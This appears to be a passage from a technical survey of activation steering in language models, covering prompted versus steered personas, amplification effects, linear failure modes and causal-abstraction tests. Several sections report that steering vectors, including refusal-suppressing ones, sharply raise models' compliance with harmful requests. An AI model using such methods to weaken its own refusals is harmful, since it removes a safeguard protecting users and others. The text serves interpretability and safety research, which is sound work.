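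A steering vector that acts as its prompt does should have the same side effects. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured one such effect, how often a model with a given persona complies with harmful requests. They built 25 personas from the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and gave them to models through either a system prompt of about 50 words or steering vectors. For about 380 harmful requests, the table shows the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe, averaged over personas.

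| Model | Prompted | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 61.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9 | 3.5 |

Whether prompting or steering is more dangerous depends on the model. Under prompting, the ranking of personas by risk was similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, but those rankings did not predict which personas were risky under steering.

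The clearest reversal involves a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was among the safest personas when prompted but gave unsafe answers 81.8% of the time when steered, the highest rate of any persona. An overly strong steering vector might explain this, so Li and colleagues matched the two methods by how clearly the persona showed in harmless conversations. The unsafe-answer rates were then 3.8% for the prompt and 81.8% for steering. When they cut the steering coefficient to a quarter, steering became less dangerous than prompting overall, but the ranking of personas was still reversed.

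Li and colleagues trace part of the reversal to the direction that represents refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conscientiousness vector points away from this direction more than any other trait's vector does, so adding it also weakens refusal. A prompt asking for a conscientious assistant has no such effect on behaviour. The vector's component against refusal is an incidental feature of the kind described for subtraction, but with serious consequences. It may come from the contrast used to build the vector, since subtraction would leave such a component if the texts low in conscientiousness contained more refusals.

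The activations also differed. At the layers most relevant to safety, system prompts and prompts with added sample dialogues gave similar activations, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.92. The cosines for steering were only 0.11 to 0.20.

This is good evidence that a steered persona can differ from a prompted one with the same description, but weaker evidence about vectors derived from the persona prompts themselves. Li and colleagues extracted one vector per trait from 200 contrasting pairs and added the vectors together for personas with several traits. The conscientious and agreeable persona was therefore a sum of two vectors, neither of which came from the prompt that asks for both traits. A vector taken from that prompt might not have affected refusal.

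### The view that both methods shift the same belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) argues that prompts and vectors have more in common than these differences suggest. On this account, a model holds something like a belief about which concept applies, for example whether it is speaking as a psychopath. Examples in the prompt change this belief by adding evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is the model's belief before it sees any evidence.

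Bayesian updating is additive in log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. With a for the steering coefficient and N for the number of examples, their model is:

log odds = b + k·a + g·N^p

The constant b is the starting belief, k is the effect of the vector, and g is the weight of the examples. The exponent p is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

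Because the terms add in log odds, the same vector can have a small or a large effect on the probability. If the log odds start at −4, a probability of about 2%, a vector that adds 2 raises the probability to 12%. If examples have already brought the log odds to −1, or 27%, the same vector takes them to 1, or 73%. Under this additive model, behaviour can change abruptly when a little more steering or a few more examples carry the log odds past zero.

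Bigelow and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question asked whether Llama would say a certain statement, and the prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with in-character answers. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the results. The predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The fitted model also predicted how many examples it would take to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97.

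This strongly supports a simple law about how the two methods combine. It is less clear that they act on the same internal variable, because two separate mechanisms that each contributed to the score of the final "Yes" or "No" would also add in log odds. The formula describes averages over many questions, and each answer is a single word, so the experiment could not have revealed the token-by-token variation that Heyman and Vandeputte found. They regard their account as complementary to this one.

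Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, object that steering takes a model to states that no prompt can produce. Prompts are sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the activations they can cause are isolated points in a continuous space. They prove that, under standard assumptions about how a model's weights are initialized, a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one of those points. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors. Even a vector designed to match a prompted activation at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next.

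The theorem concerns exact equality, so it leaves open whether a prompt could come close to matching the steered activations. Two activations could differ in the ninth decimal place and still lead to the same belief and the same answer. The paper's experiments on Llama-3.2-1B compared a vector that suppresses refusal with prompts containing up to 64 examples of a model complying with requests it would normally refuse. As the number of examples grew, the prompted model behaved more like the steered model, but its activations moved further from the steered ones.

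Mishra and colleagues conclude that the two methods produce similar results in different ways. But they measured the distance over the whole activation, which a prompt with 64 examples also affects by changing the length, topics and style of the context. Both methods could shift the same belief in the same direction while the rest of the activation diverges. To rule this out, one would have to measure the component along the steering vector separately.

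One of Bigelow and colleagues' results fits their account less well. If examples are evidence that moves activations toward a concept, contrasting prompts with many examples should give a clearer vector than contrasting single questions. But when they built both kinds of vector and scaled them to the same length, the vectors from many examples affected behaviour less. They don't have an explanation yet.

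## What amplification does, and where linear steering fails

When a sycophancy vector has too little effect, researchers usually raise the steering coefficient. This never makes the disposition a larger share of the vector, because it scales every component equally. In the earlier toy vector (2, 1.5, 0), it multiplies the disposition (2) and "I have been instructed" (1.5) by the same factor.

Amplification can still change what appears in the text, because later layers don't respond in proportion to what is added. Suppose the instruction component affects the output only when it exceeds 3, while the disposition component's effect grows until that component reaches 4 and then levels off.

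| Coefficient | Vector added | Effect of the disposition | Effect of the incidental feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.5, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 3, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | (6, 4.5, 0) | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | (8, 6, 0) | 4 | 3 |

At a coefficient of 1 or 2, the researcher sees only flattery and might conclude that the vector contains nothing else. At 3, the answers also start to sound like a model playing a part. If the threshold applied to the disposition instead, the incidental feature would appear first and the flattery later, so amplification can also make a vector look better. The result also depends on the user's question. If its text already contributes 2 to the second dimension, the total at a coefficient of 1 is 3.5, which is enough for the incidental feature to appear.

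The threshold can be gradual. In the additive law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, steering shifts the log odds of a behaviour in proportion to the coefficient. If a side effect starts at log odds of −6 and each unit of the coefficient adds 2, its probability is about 2% at a coefficient of 1 and 50% at 3.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a side effect of this kind. With one of its three steering methods, a compassion vector lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the coefficient reached 4. Steering for honesty did not lengthen answers, and with the other two methods, compassionate answers were no longer than those of a model prompted to be compassionate. The vector may have contained a length component that was too weak to notice at lower coefficients. The extra length could also be a symptom of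 damaged text, since a model whose output has become incoherent may not stop.

### Which words win when a vector is amplified

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what the coefficient does to each word. They use a simplified language model in which a concept is a set of tokens, every context belongs to one concept, and training has been perfect. For a difference-in-means vector, the probability of token z at a coefficient of a is then proportional to:

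p(z) · exp(a · M(z))

Here p(z) is the token's probability without steering. M(z) is the token's average log probability after positive contexts minus its average after negative ones, so it measures how distinctive the token is of positive contexts.

As the coefficient rises, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average over the model's output. Steering also raises that average, so most tokens become more likely, peak, and then become less likely as probability shifts to tokens with larger M. Only the tokens with the largest M keep gaining probability. Tokens outside the concept reach their peak at lower coefficients than tokens inside it, which leaves a range of coefficients where the concept is strong and the output is still varied. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so no single coefficient is best for every prompt.

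In the simplified model, the positive and negative contexts differ only in the concept, so the concept's own tokens are guaranteed to have the largest M. With real contrasts this isn't guaranteed, and amplification favours the tokens that most distinguish the two sets of texts, even if they are rare and have little to do with the disposition. Suppose "good" is five times as likely in the sycophantic texts as in the others, and a certain emoji, rare in both, is a hundred times as likely. Suppose also that without steering, the model gives "good" a probability of 20% and the emoji 0.01%. By the same formula, "good" is 100 times as likely as the emoji at a coefficient of 1 and 5 times as likely at 2, but at 3 the emoji is 4 times as likely as "good".

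Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts, using vectors built from prompts much like persona vectors. As predicted, most tokens they tracked became more likely and then less likely as the coefficient increased, and a few tokens dominated at very high coefficients. At a coefficient of 200, the most likely words for the sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". The optimism vector made "cheerful" likely, but also "religious", and the lying vector made "spiritual" likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the words as related to their concepts, which is fair for most of them. But an optimist need not be religious, so some of these words may reflect incidental associations in the generated texts.

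### What large coefficients do to the rest of the activation

Transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward step, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else in the activation. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the toy vector, with length 2.5, is at right angles to it. After steering and rescaling back to length 10, the part from the original activation has length 9.7 at a coefficient of 1, 8 at a coefficient of 3 and only 2 at a coefficient of 20. The original activation includes what the model has computed about the user's question, so strong steering makes the question harder for later layers to use.

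Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the coefficient grows without limit, the model's output depends only on the vector, not on the prompt. A model in this state no longer responds to situations, so it can't show a disposition. Its output can still help researchers find which words the vector promotes.

Damage begins well before this limit. For small coefficients, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive the increase in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

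increase ≈ ½ · V · a²

V is the variance of M over the tokens the model would normally produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling the coefficient quadruples the damage. V reflects every difference between the positive and negative texts, so incidental differences will generally also add to the damage. On a million tokens of web text, the real models showed the predicted U-shaped curve around zero and a plateau at large coefficients.

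In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure steering's intended effect separately from the damage it does. They take a question with two matched answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They measure the model's preference by the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They measure what they call utility by the answers' combined probability, which falls when the model becomes more likely to write something incoherent or off-topic. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, preference at first changed in proportion to the steering coefficient, then more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions.

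Xu and colleagues explain this with a manifold, their term for a region of activations that the model encountered in training. Later layers can reliably process activations in or near this region, but steering in a straight line eventually leaves it. They model reliability as falling with distance from the region, and for difference-in-means vectors this accounts for 95 to 99% of the variation in both measures. But the curves being fitted are smooth and the formula for preference has up to nine adjustable parameters, so almost any account of gradual decline could fit them.

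*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers more direct support. It uses a model of normal activations to move steered activations back toward the normal range. This correction helps most at large coefficients, as we would expect if leaving the normal range causes the damage.

The damage can eventually hide the trait too. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on their 50 behaviours. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell steadily to nearly zero. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and declined earlier than characters such as pirates. In experiments by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, however, the share of answers showing the concept mostly rose along an S-shaped curve and stayed high. The scoring may explain the difference. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' judge only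 recorded whether the concept was present, so a string of related words might have counted, but Bas and Novak's judge rated how well the answer showed the trait.

Bas and Novak also found, in an example with a vegan persona, that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. The toy example suggests why. With one pair, the random topic component is 3, and a coefficient of 3 raises it to 9. With 100 pairs, it is typically 0.3, and the same coefficient raises it only to 0.9. More data therefore allows a higher coefficient before random components cause trouble, but it doesn't help with constant components such as the instruction.

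*Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in persona experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, amplifying a trait made coherence collapse earlier and more steeply than suppressing it did. One plausible reason is that answers without the trait are close to what the model normally writes. Declining scores on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the collapse, so researchers need to check the coherence of the steered answers directly.

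### Why some behaviours are easier to steer than others

Steering often fails even at moderate coefficients, where the text is still readable. Braun investigated why in a 2025 thesis, which extends the workshop paper by Braun and colleagues. Both use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets on which Tan and colleagues found large differences in steerability. For each dataset, Braun built a vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions at a coefficient of 1.

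Braun did this for seven types of prompt, each with at least one of three additions: a filled-in answer, an instruction asking for the behaviour or its opposite, and five worked examples at the start. Without any of these, the positive and negative prompts would be identical. The effect in the table is the change in the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to the other answer. The ranges cover the seven prompt types.

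| Datasets | Average effect | Questions moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5 to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29 to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

The share of questions that moved the wrong way ranged from 3 to 50% across datasets. As long as the response is roughly linear, raising the coefficient moves the answers to these questions further in the wrong direction. For example, an answer that moves 0.5 the wrong way at a coefficient of 1 moves 1.5 at a coefficient of 3.

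Two geometric properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. The first, discussed under averaging, is how closely the individual differences agree with their mean. The second is how much conflicting differences cancel, which Braun measured by dividing the average length of the differences in each dataset by the length of their mean. If all the differences pointed the same way, this ratio would be 1. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Because the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference is about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

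The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projected both groups onto the vector and computed a discriminability index:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

A higher d′ means the gap between the group means is larger relative to the spread within the groups. Suppose the positive mean is at 1 and the negative mean is at −1, so a coefficient of 1 moves every activation up by 2. If the spread is small, almost all the negative activations end up among the positive ones. If the spread is large, a negative activation might start at −3 and only reach −1, the original negative mean.

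Bas and Novak found no such relationship. Across their 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score. But they didn't divide the separation by the spread, and they scored free-form answers. The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show whether d′ would predict steering in ordinary conversation.

Braun also projected the activations onto directions chosen by two methods designed to separate classes. Along these directions, positive and negative activations barely overlapped, even in datasets that steered poorly. This separation does not establish that the behaviour has a clean direction that the difference in means misses, because Braun displayed the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with so many more dimensions than points, a flat boundary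 can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing whether the direction is real would require activations left out of the fitting.

### Similar averages from different vectors

Vectors from the seven prompt types pointed in very different directions but tended to work well on the same datasets. For many pairs of types, the correlation between their effects across datasets was above 0.8. No type was consistently better than the rest.

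The agreement was much weaker for individual questions. The vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with several others, so it tended to work on questions where they did poorly. Two vectors can therefore have the same average score but different effects.

Braun concludes that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation to the same nonlinear behaviour, and that better training data probably can't make steering reliable. The results fit equally well with another explanation, that each vector combines a shared component for the behaviour with incidental features of its prompt type, and fails on questions where those features matter. All seven prompt types also used the same questions and answer options for a given dataset, so any confound in the questions would affect every vector. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that rewording the prompt will help, but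 it did not test training data with a different range of topics.

Braun acknowledges that the results are correlational, because agreement, separation and steerability could all depend on whether the model has a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. All the test questions also used the format with a filled-in answer slot, which may have favoured vectors from similar prompts.

### When a behaviour has several forms

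One direction may not be enough to capture a behaviour that takes distinct forms. Sycophancy, for example, includes both praising a weak poem and giving in when a user disputes a correct answer. Suppose praising corresponds to a shift of (2, 0) and giving in corresponds to a shift of (0, 2). If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the difference in means is (1, 1). When the model is responding to a weak poem, a coefficient of 1 produces only half the shift toward praise, while a coefficient of 2 produces the full shift but adds an equally large shift toward giving in. No coefficient produces each form only where it belongs, even though the vector contains only sycophancy.

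Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, state precisely when a single vector is enough. They treat steering as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. If positive and negative activations form two clouds with normal distributions, the best map is:

T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁)

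Here m₁ and m₂ are the centres of the negative and positive clouds, and the matrix A adjusts for differences in their shape. If the shapes are the same, A has no effect and the map becomes x + (m₂ − m₁), which is difference-in-means steering. If the positive cloud is narrower, activations far from the negative centre need a different shift from those near it. If the clouds consist of several clusters, each cluster may need a shift in a different direction.

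The method they propose therefore adapts the vector to the input:

1. Group the negative activations into clusters, and do the same for the positive ones.
2. Match each negative cluster with nearby positive clusters. A cluster can have several partners.
3. Compute the difference between the centres of each matched pair.
4. During generation, add a weighted average of these differences, with more weight for clusters close to the current activation.

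Abdullaev and colleagues tested this method on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It was more effective than a single vector at making models comply with harmful requests and at reducing toxic text, with no loss in general language ability. A version that kept only the main directions among the cluster differences worked as well or better. The behaviours therefore seem to need more than one direction, but not a separate one for every input.

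The improvement is good evidence that one constant vector was not the best intervention, but weaker evidence that the concept has several forms. The clustering method, k-means, divides any set of points into as many clusters as the researcher requests. Harmful requests can cluster by subject, such as weapons or fraud, even if the model refuses them all in the same way. An adaptive vector might then do better because it avoids contamination from the wrong topic.

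### When a behaviour lies on a curve

A model can also represent a concept along a single curve. On the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where no day is clearly nearest. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along the curve with steering along the straight line, on questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday in order, while steering along the line made it jump between non-adjacent days. The outputs along the curve also looked more like the model's normal outputs.

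When representations lie on a curve, raising the coefficient does not just strengthen the same effect. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, the vector from Monday to Thursday leaves the circle after Thursday, so amplifying it never leads to Friday. Similarly, amplifying a vector from frank to mildly flattering answers might not produce extreme flattery if the trait's direction changes as the flattery increases.

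*Curveball Steering* (2026) tests artificial data with adjustable curvature and finds that steering along a curved path has a larger advantage over steering along a straight one when the curvature is high. Almost any curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, which may be why modest coefficients often work. The evidence for curves comes mainly from ordered concepts such as weekdays, and it is unclear how strongly dispositions such as sycophancy curve.

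### Wrong content or wrong shape

A steering vector can fail because it captures the wrong content, such as the wording of the prompt or the fact of being instructed. It can also fail when it captures the right content but a single direction represents that content poorly, as when the vector averages praise and giving in. Either problem may cause reversed effects, low agreement between training pairs, and side effects at high coefficients, so none of these symptoms identifies the cause.

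Finding a constant vector that works better can show that the original vector had the wrong content. Xu and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-2-9B toward the answers a psychopathic character would give to two-choice questions. The unsteered model gave those answers 50% of the time. A difference-in-means vector raised this only to 53%, while three vectors trained for the task raised it to 97 to 99%. The trained vectors were also constant, so linear steering could produce these answers, and the difference-in-means vector failed because it pointed in the wrong direction. These results don't establish that the trained vectors represent psychopathy, because training rewarded the target answers regardless of how the vectors produced them.

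*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) tries to repair the content directly. It argues that difference-in-means vectors contain spurious signals and also miss useful ones because the data are limited. Its method subtracts features whose descriptions don't fit the concept and adds others whose descriptions do:

v′ = α₁·v − α₂·v(noise) + α₃·v(useful)

This changes the proportions of the components, which a single coefficient can't do. But it depends on accurate descriptions of the features, and the result is still one straight line.

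*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies directions in the outputs of attention heads that are reliably more active when a concept is present, but that suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted. These directions differ from the reversals Braun found, which affect only some questions. A difference in means depends only on what is more active in the positive examples, so it can include such a direction. Amplifying the vector would then strengthen a component that works against the behaviour. The direction may have this effect because it helps the model restrain a behaviour that is already under way.

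To detect a problem of shape, researchers would need to compare the best constant vector they can train with an input-dependent one on the same questions, at equal coherence. If the constant vector does just as well, shape was not the obstacle. If it does worse, the behaviour may have several forms or lie on a curve, but the input-dependent vector may also be compensating for topics in the data. If the input-dependent vector still did better when every topic was equally common on the positive and negative sides, that would be better evidence that one direction is too few.

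## Causal abstraction tests of a prompt-derived vector

Comparing two vectors shows which steers better, but not whether the prompt affects the model's behavior through either. To test that, researchers need to intervene on the activations the prompt produces. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such interventions can establish. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) proposes it as a common foundation for methods that explain what a network computes.

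In one sense we already know every causal fact about a language model, because we can read all its weights and activations. What we lack is a description short enough to understand. Geiger and colleagues therefore compare the network with a high-level causal model, which has only a few named variables. For a sycophancy prompt, it might be:

instruction → disposition → answer ← question

The instruction sets the disposition, and the answer depends on both the disposition and the question, because a question about a weak poem allows more flattery than an arithmetic question does.

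Researchers connect this model to the network by specifying an alignment, which gives each variable a non-overlapping part of the network and a rule for translating that part's state into the variable's value. They ignore any part they don't assign. A part can be a direction in activation space rather than a single entry of the activation, because the theory allows researchers to rotate the axes first. Here the disposition would correspond to the activation's component along the steering vector at some layer.

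The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if changing the component in the network and translating the result gives the same answer as changing the variable in the high-level model. The two answers rarely match perfectly, so Geiger and colleagues also define a graded version, which summarises how far they differ over a chosen set of such interventions.

The usual intervention is an interchange, which replaces one part of the activation in a run on a base input with the same part's value from a run on a source input. Researchers also use interchanges to find the attention heads for a function vector. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the high-level model predicts flattery after each of 100 swaps and the network flatters after 70 of them, the accuracy is 70%.

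### Why adding a vector is a weaker test

The researcher picks the strength of the intervention in a steering experiment, but an interchange intervention uses the strength the model computed for the source input.

Suppose the component along the vector is 1 without the instruction. With the instruction, it is 3 where the answer starts to judge the poem and 1.2 in the middle of a long word. An interchange therefore adds 2 at the start of the judgement and 0.2 inside the word, while a steering experiment might add 8 at both positions. If the model flatters after an addition of 8 but not after the interchange, the direction can produce flattery, but the prompt doesn't produce it by changing this component at this layer.

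If the vector is a difference in means taken from the same tokens that the researcher swaps, the average swap is equivalent to adding the vector with a coefficient of 1. A vector that works only at a coefficient of 5 therefore requires five times the average shift that the prompt itself causes in that direction.

### The swap for a prompt-derived vector

Let u be the steering vector rescaled to length one. The base run contains a question and an answer, and the source run contains the same text after the instruction. At each shared token, Δ is again the instruction's effect on the activation, h(with) − h(without), and u·Δ is how far the instruction moves the activation along u. Four interventions at one layer then test the vector:

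- **Copy along u.** In the unprompted run, replace the activation with h(without) + (u·Δ)·u. If the prompt works through u, flattery should appear.
- **Copy everything else.** In the unprompted run, use h(without) + Δ − (u·Δ)·u. Flattery should not appear.
- **Remove along u.** In the prompted run, use h(with) − (u·Δ)·u. Flattery should disappear.
- **Copy the whole activation.** In the unprompted run, use h(with). This is whole-state patching, and it shows how much of the prompt's effect passes through these tokens at this layer.

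When the model writes freely, the two runs must process the same generated text. The researcher can take each new token from the run under intervention and append it to the other run before computing the next Δ.

The table shows three invented outcomes for a model whose flattery score is 20 without the prompt and 80 with it.

| Outcome | Copy along u | Copy everything else | Copy the whole activation |
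|---|---|---|---|
| The vector carries most of the effect | 47 | 23 | 50 |
| The vector carries almost none of it | 22 | 48 | 50 |
| The rest works against the vector | 65 | 5 | 50 |

The full effect of the prompt is 60 points, but only 30 of them pass through the swapped activations, so 30 is the right benchmark for the vector. By that measure, the vector carries nearly everything available at that layer. Comparing 47 with 80 would wrongly suggest that it misses most of the disposition.

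### Later tokens still attend to the prompt

The swap changes only the tokens that both runs share. In the prompted run, the instruction's keys and values stay in the cache, where every layer above the swap can still attend to them. Removing the component along u at layer 16 may therefore have little effect, because layers 17 and up can restore it. The unprompted run has no instruction to attend to, so the swap supplies only what had accumulated by layer 16 and omits anything later layers would have added.

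Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a condition under which whole-state patching reproduces the full effect exactly. The swap must cover everything through which the input can reach the output. Two kinds of site qualify:

- every token position at one layer, provided the two inputs have the same length and their positions line up
- the last layer's activation at the last token, which the model converts directly into probabilities for the next token

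The shared tokens alone don't qualify, because the output also depends on the instruction's tokens. One fix is to give the base run a neutral instruction of the same length and swap the instruction's positions too. Another is to swap at every layer above the chosen one, which makes sense if the persona enters through many layers, as Sun and colleagues' experiments on the attention cache suggest.

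At the least, researchers should run the whole-state version of the removal. If replacing the entire activation at the shared tokens with its unprompted value leaves the flattery intact, then failing to remove it along u is not evidence against u. Partial swaps can also overshoot, because a run that mixes two inputs can produce a more extreme output than either input alone. On one sentiment task in Pythia-410m, a small open model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the whole activation at just two words changed the output by about 120% of the full effect.

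### Learning the direction instead of subtracting

The direction in a swap need not come from subtraction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a high-level model and pairs of inputs, and work out which output the model predicts after each swap.
2. Rotate the network's activation into new axes and swap the first axis, or the first few, between the two runs.
3. Measure the probability that the network gives to the predicted output, and adjust the rotation to raise it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
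4. Measure interchange accuracy on new pairs.

DAS can find a variable that a difference in means misses because of a confound. But it searches for directions that change the output, and the network may not normally use such a direction to produce that output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so the paper calls it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the paper calls it dormant.

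With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, a swap along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had copied the source input. But the third unit hasn't changed. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed a coin to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had traced the model's method to a few attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward network in layer 8. They used DAS to look for this signal inside that feed-forward network and in the residual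 stream after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one in the model's output. At 100%, neither name has an advantage on average, and above 100% the wrong name does, which is the aim of the swap.

| What the swap copied | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that site | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
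| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward network, copying the activation along one direction had a large effect, but copying the whole activation had none. Removing the part of the direction with no connection to the output eliminated most of the effect. An effective direction could be found even after the feed-forward network's weights were replaced with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three kinds of copying gave similar results.

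Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this illusion because every earlier component's contribution to a token passes through it. Inside a feed-forward network, the real signal can bypass the site of the swap. Steering vectors should benefit, since researchers usually take them from the residual stream. But the protection is only partial if the swap covers only some of the tokens, because information can still bypass it through the others.

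### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The combination (0, −1, 2) of hidden units has no effect on the output, because 2·(−1) + 2 = 0. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with this combination, so it too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject a correct direction.

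Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, on a task that the model gets right 91.6% of the time. They take this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the measured shift in preference can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured shift is about 50%, but the answer stays the same. When they ran DAS themselves, interchange accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward network, so the two groups agree about where the signal is.

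Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it never changes the answer alone. Both arguments are reasonable, but the objection to the toy test is more damaging, because it means that removing the disconnected part can't serve as a general test of whether a direction is genuine. Comparing the direction with everything at the same site avoids this flaw, because in the toy network swapping all three units gives 5, just as swapping the third unit does.

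Another experiment used facts, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits a trivial high-level model, "return whatever the source run would return", and need not work for any other fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version, says that the effect appears strongest when the method overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both this version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

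The trivial model is also a problem for prompt-derived vectors. If every source run contains "be sycophantic" and every base run lacks it, the trivial model "do what the prompted run does" predicts the same outputs as the model "be sycophantic", so even perfect interchange accuracy would not show which model is correct.

### Harmless and harmful departures from normal activations

A swapped activation combines parts of two runs, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and a variant of DAS. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

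Some of these departures are harmless. A change in directions that do not affect later computation does not change the output. Neither does a swap that changes a component's size but not its sign, if later layers depend only on the sign. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that does not affect the final output can still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

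The harmful kind activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example uses a mean difference, so it applies directly to steering. A small network has four inputs and three hidden units, and it chooses class A if any hidden unit is active. Each class has two natural activations:

| | Activation | Hidden units |
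|---|---|---|
| Class A, form 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) |
| Class A, form 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Class B, form 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Class B, form 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Class B, form 1, plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

The mean of A minus the mean of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first form of B makes the network choose A, so a steering experiment would count as a success. But the vector has this effect through the third hidden unit, which neither form of A activates.

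When Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest point between the two natural forms of A, the network no longer chooses A. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two forms and activates no hidden unit. The example therefore depends on A having two distinct forms whose average is not an example of A. A sycophancy vector averaged over praising weak poems and giving in to objections could have the same problem.

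A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the third unit also feeds a third class, C, as does a number supplied by the context. The steered network chooses A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without steering, the number would have to reach at least 1 to produce C. Similarly, a vector that passes every test on poems might behave unexpectedly on medical questions. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they push activations from their natural range.

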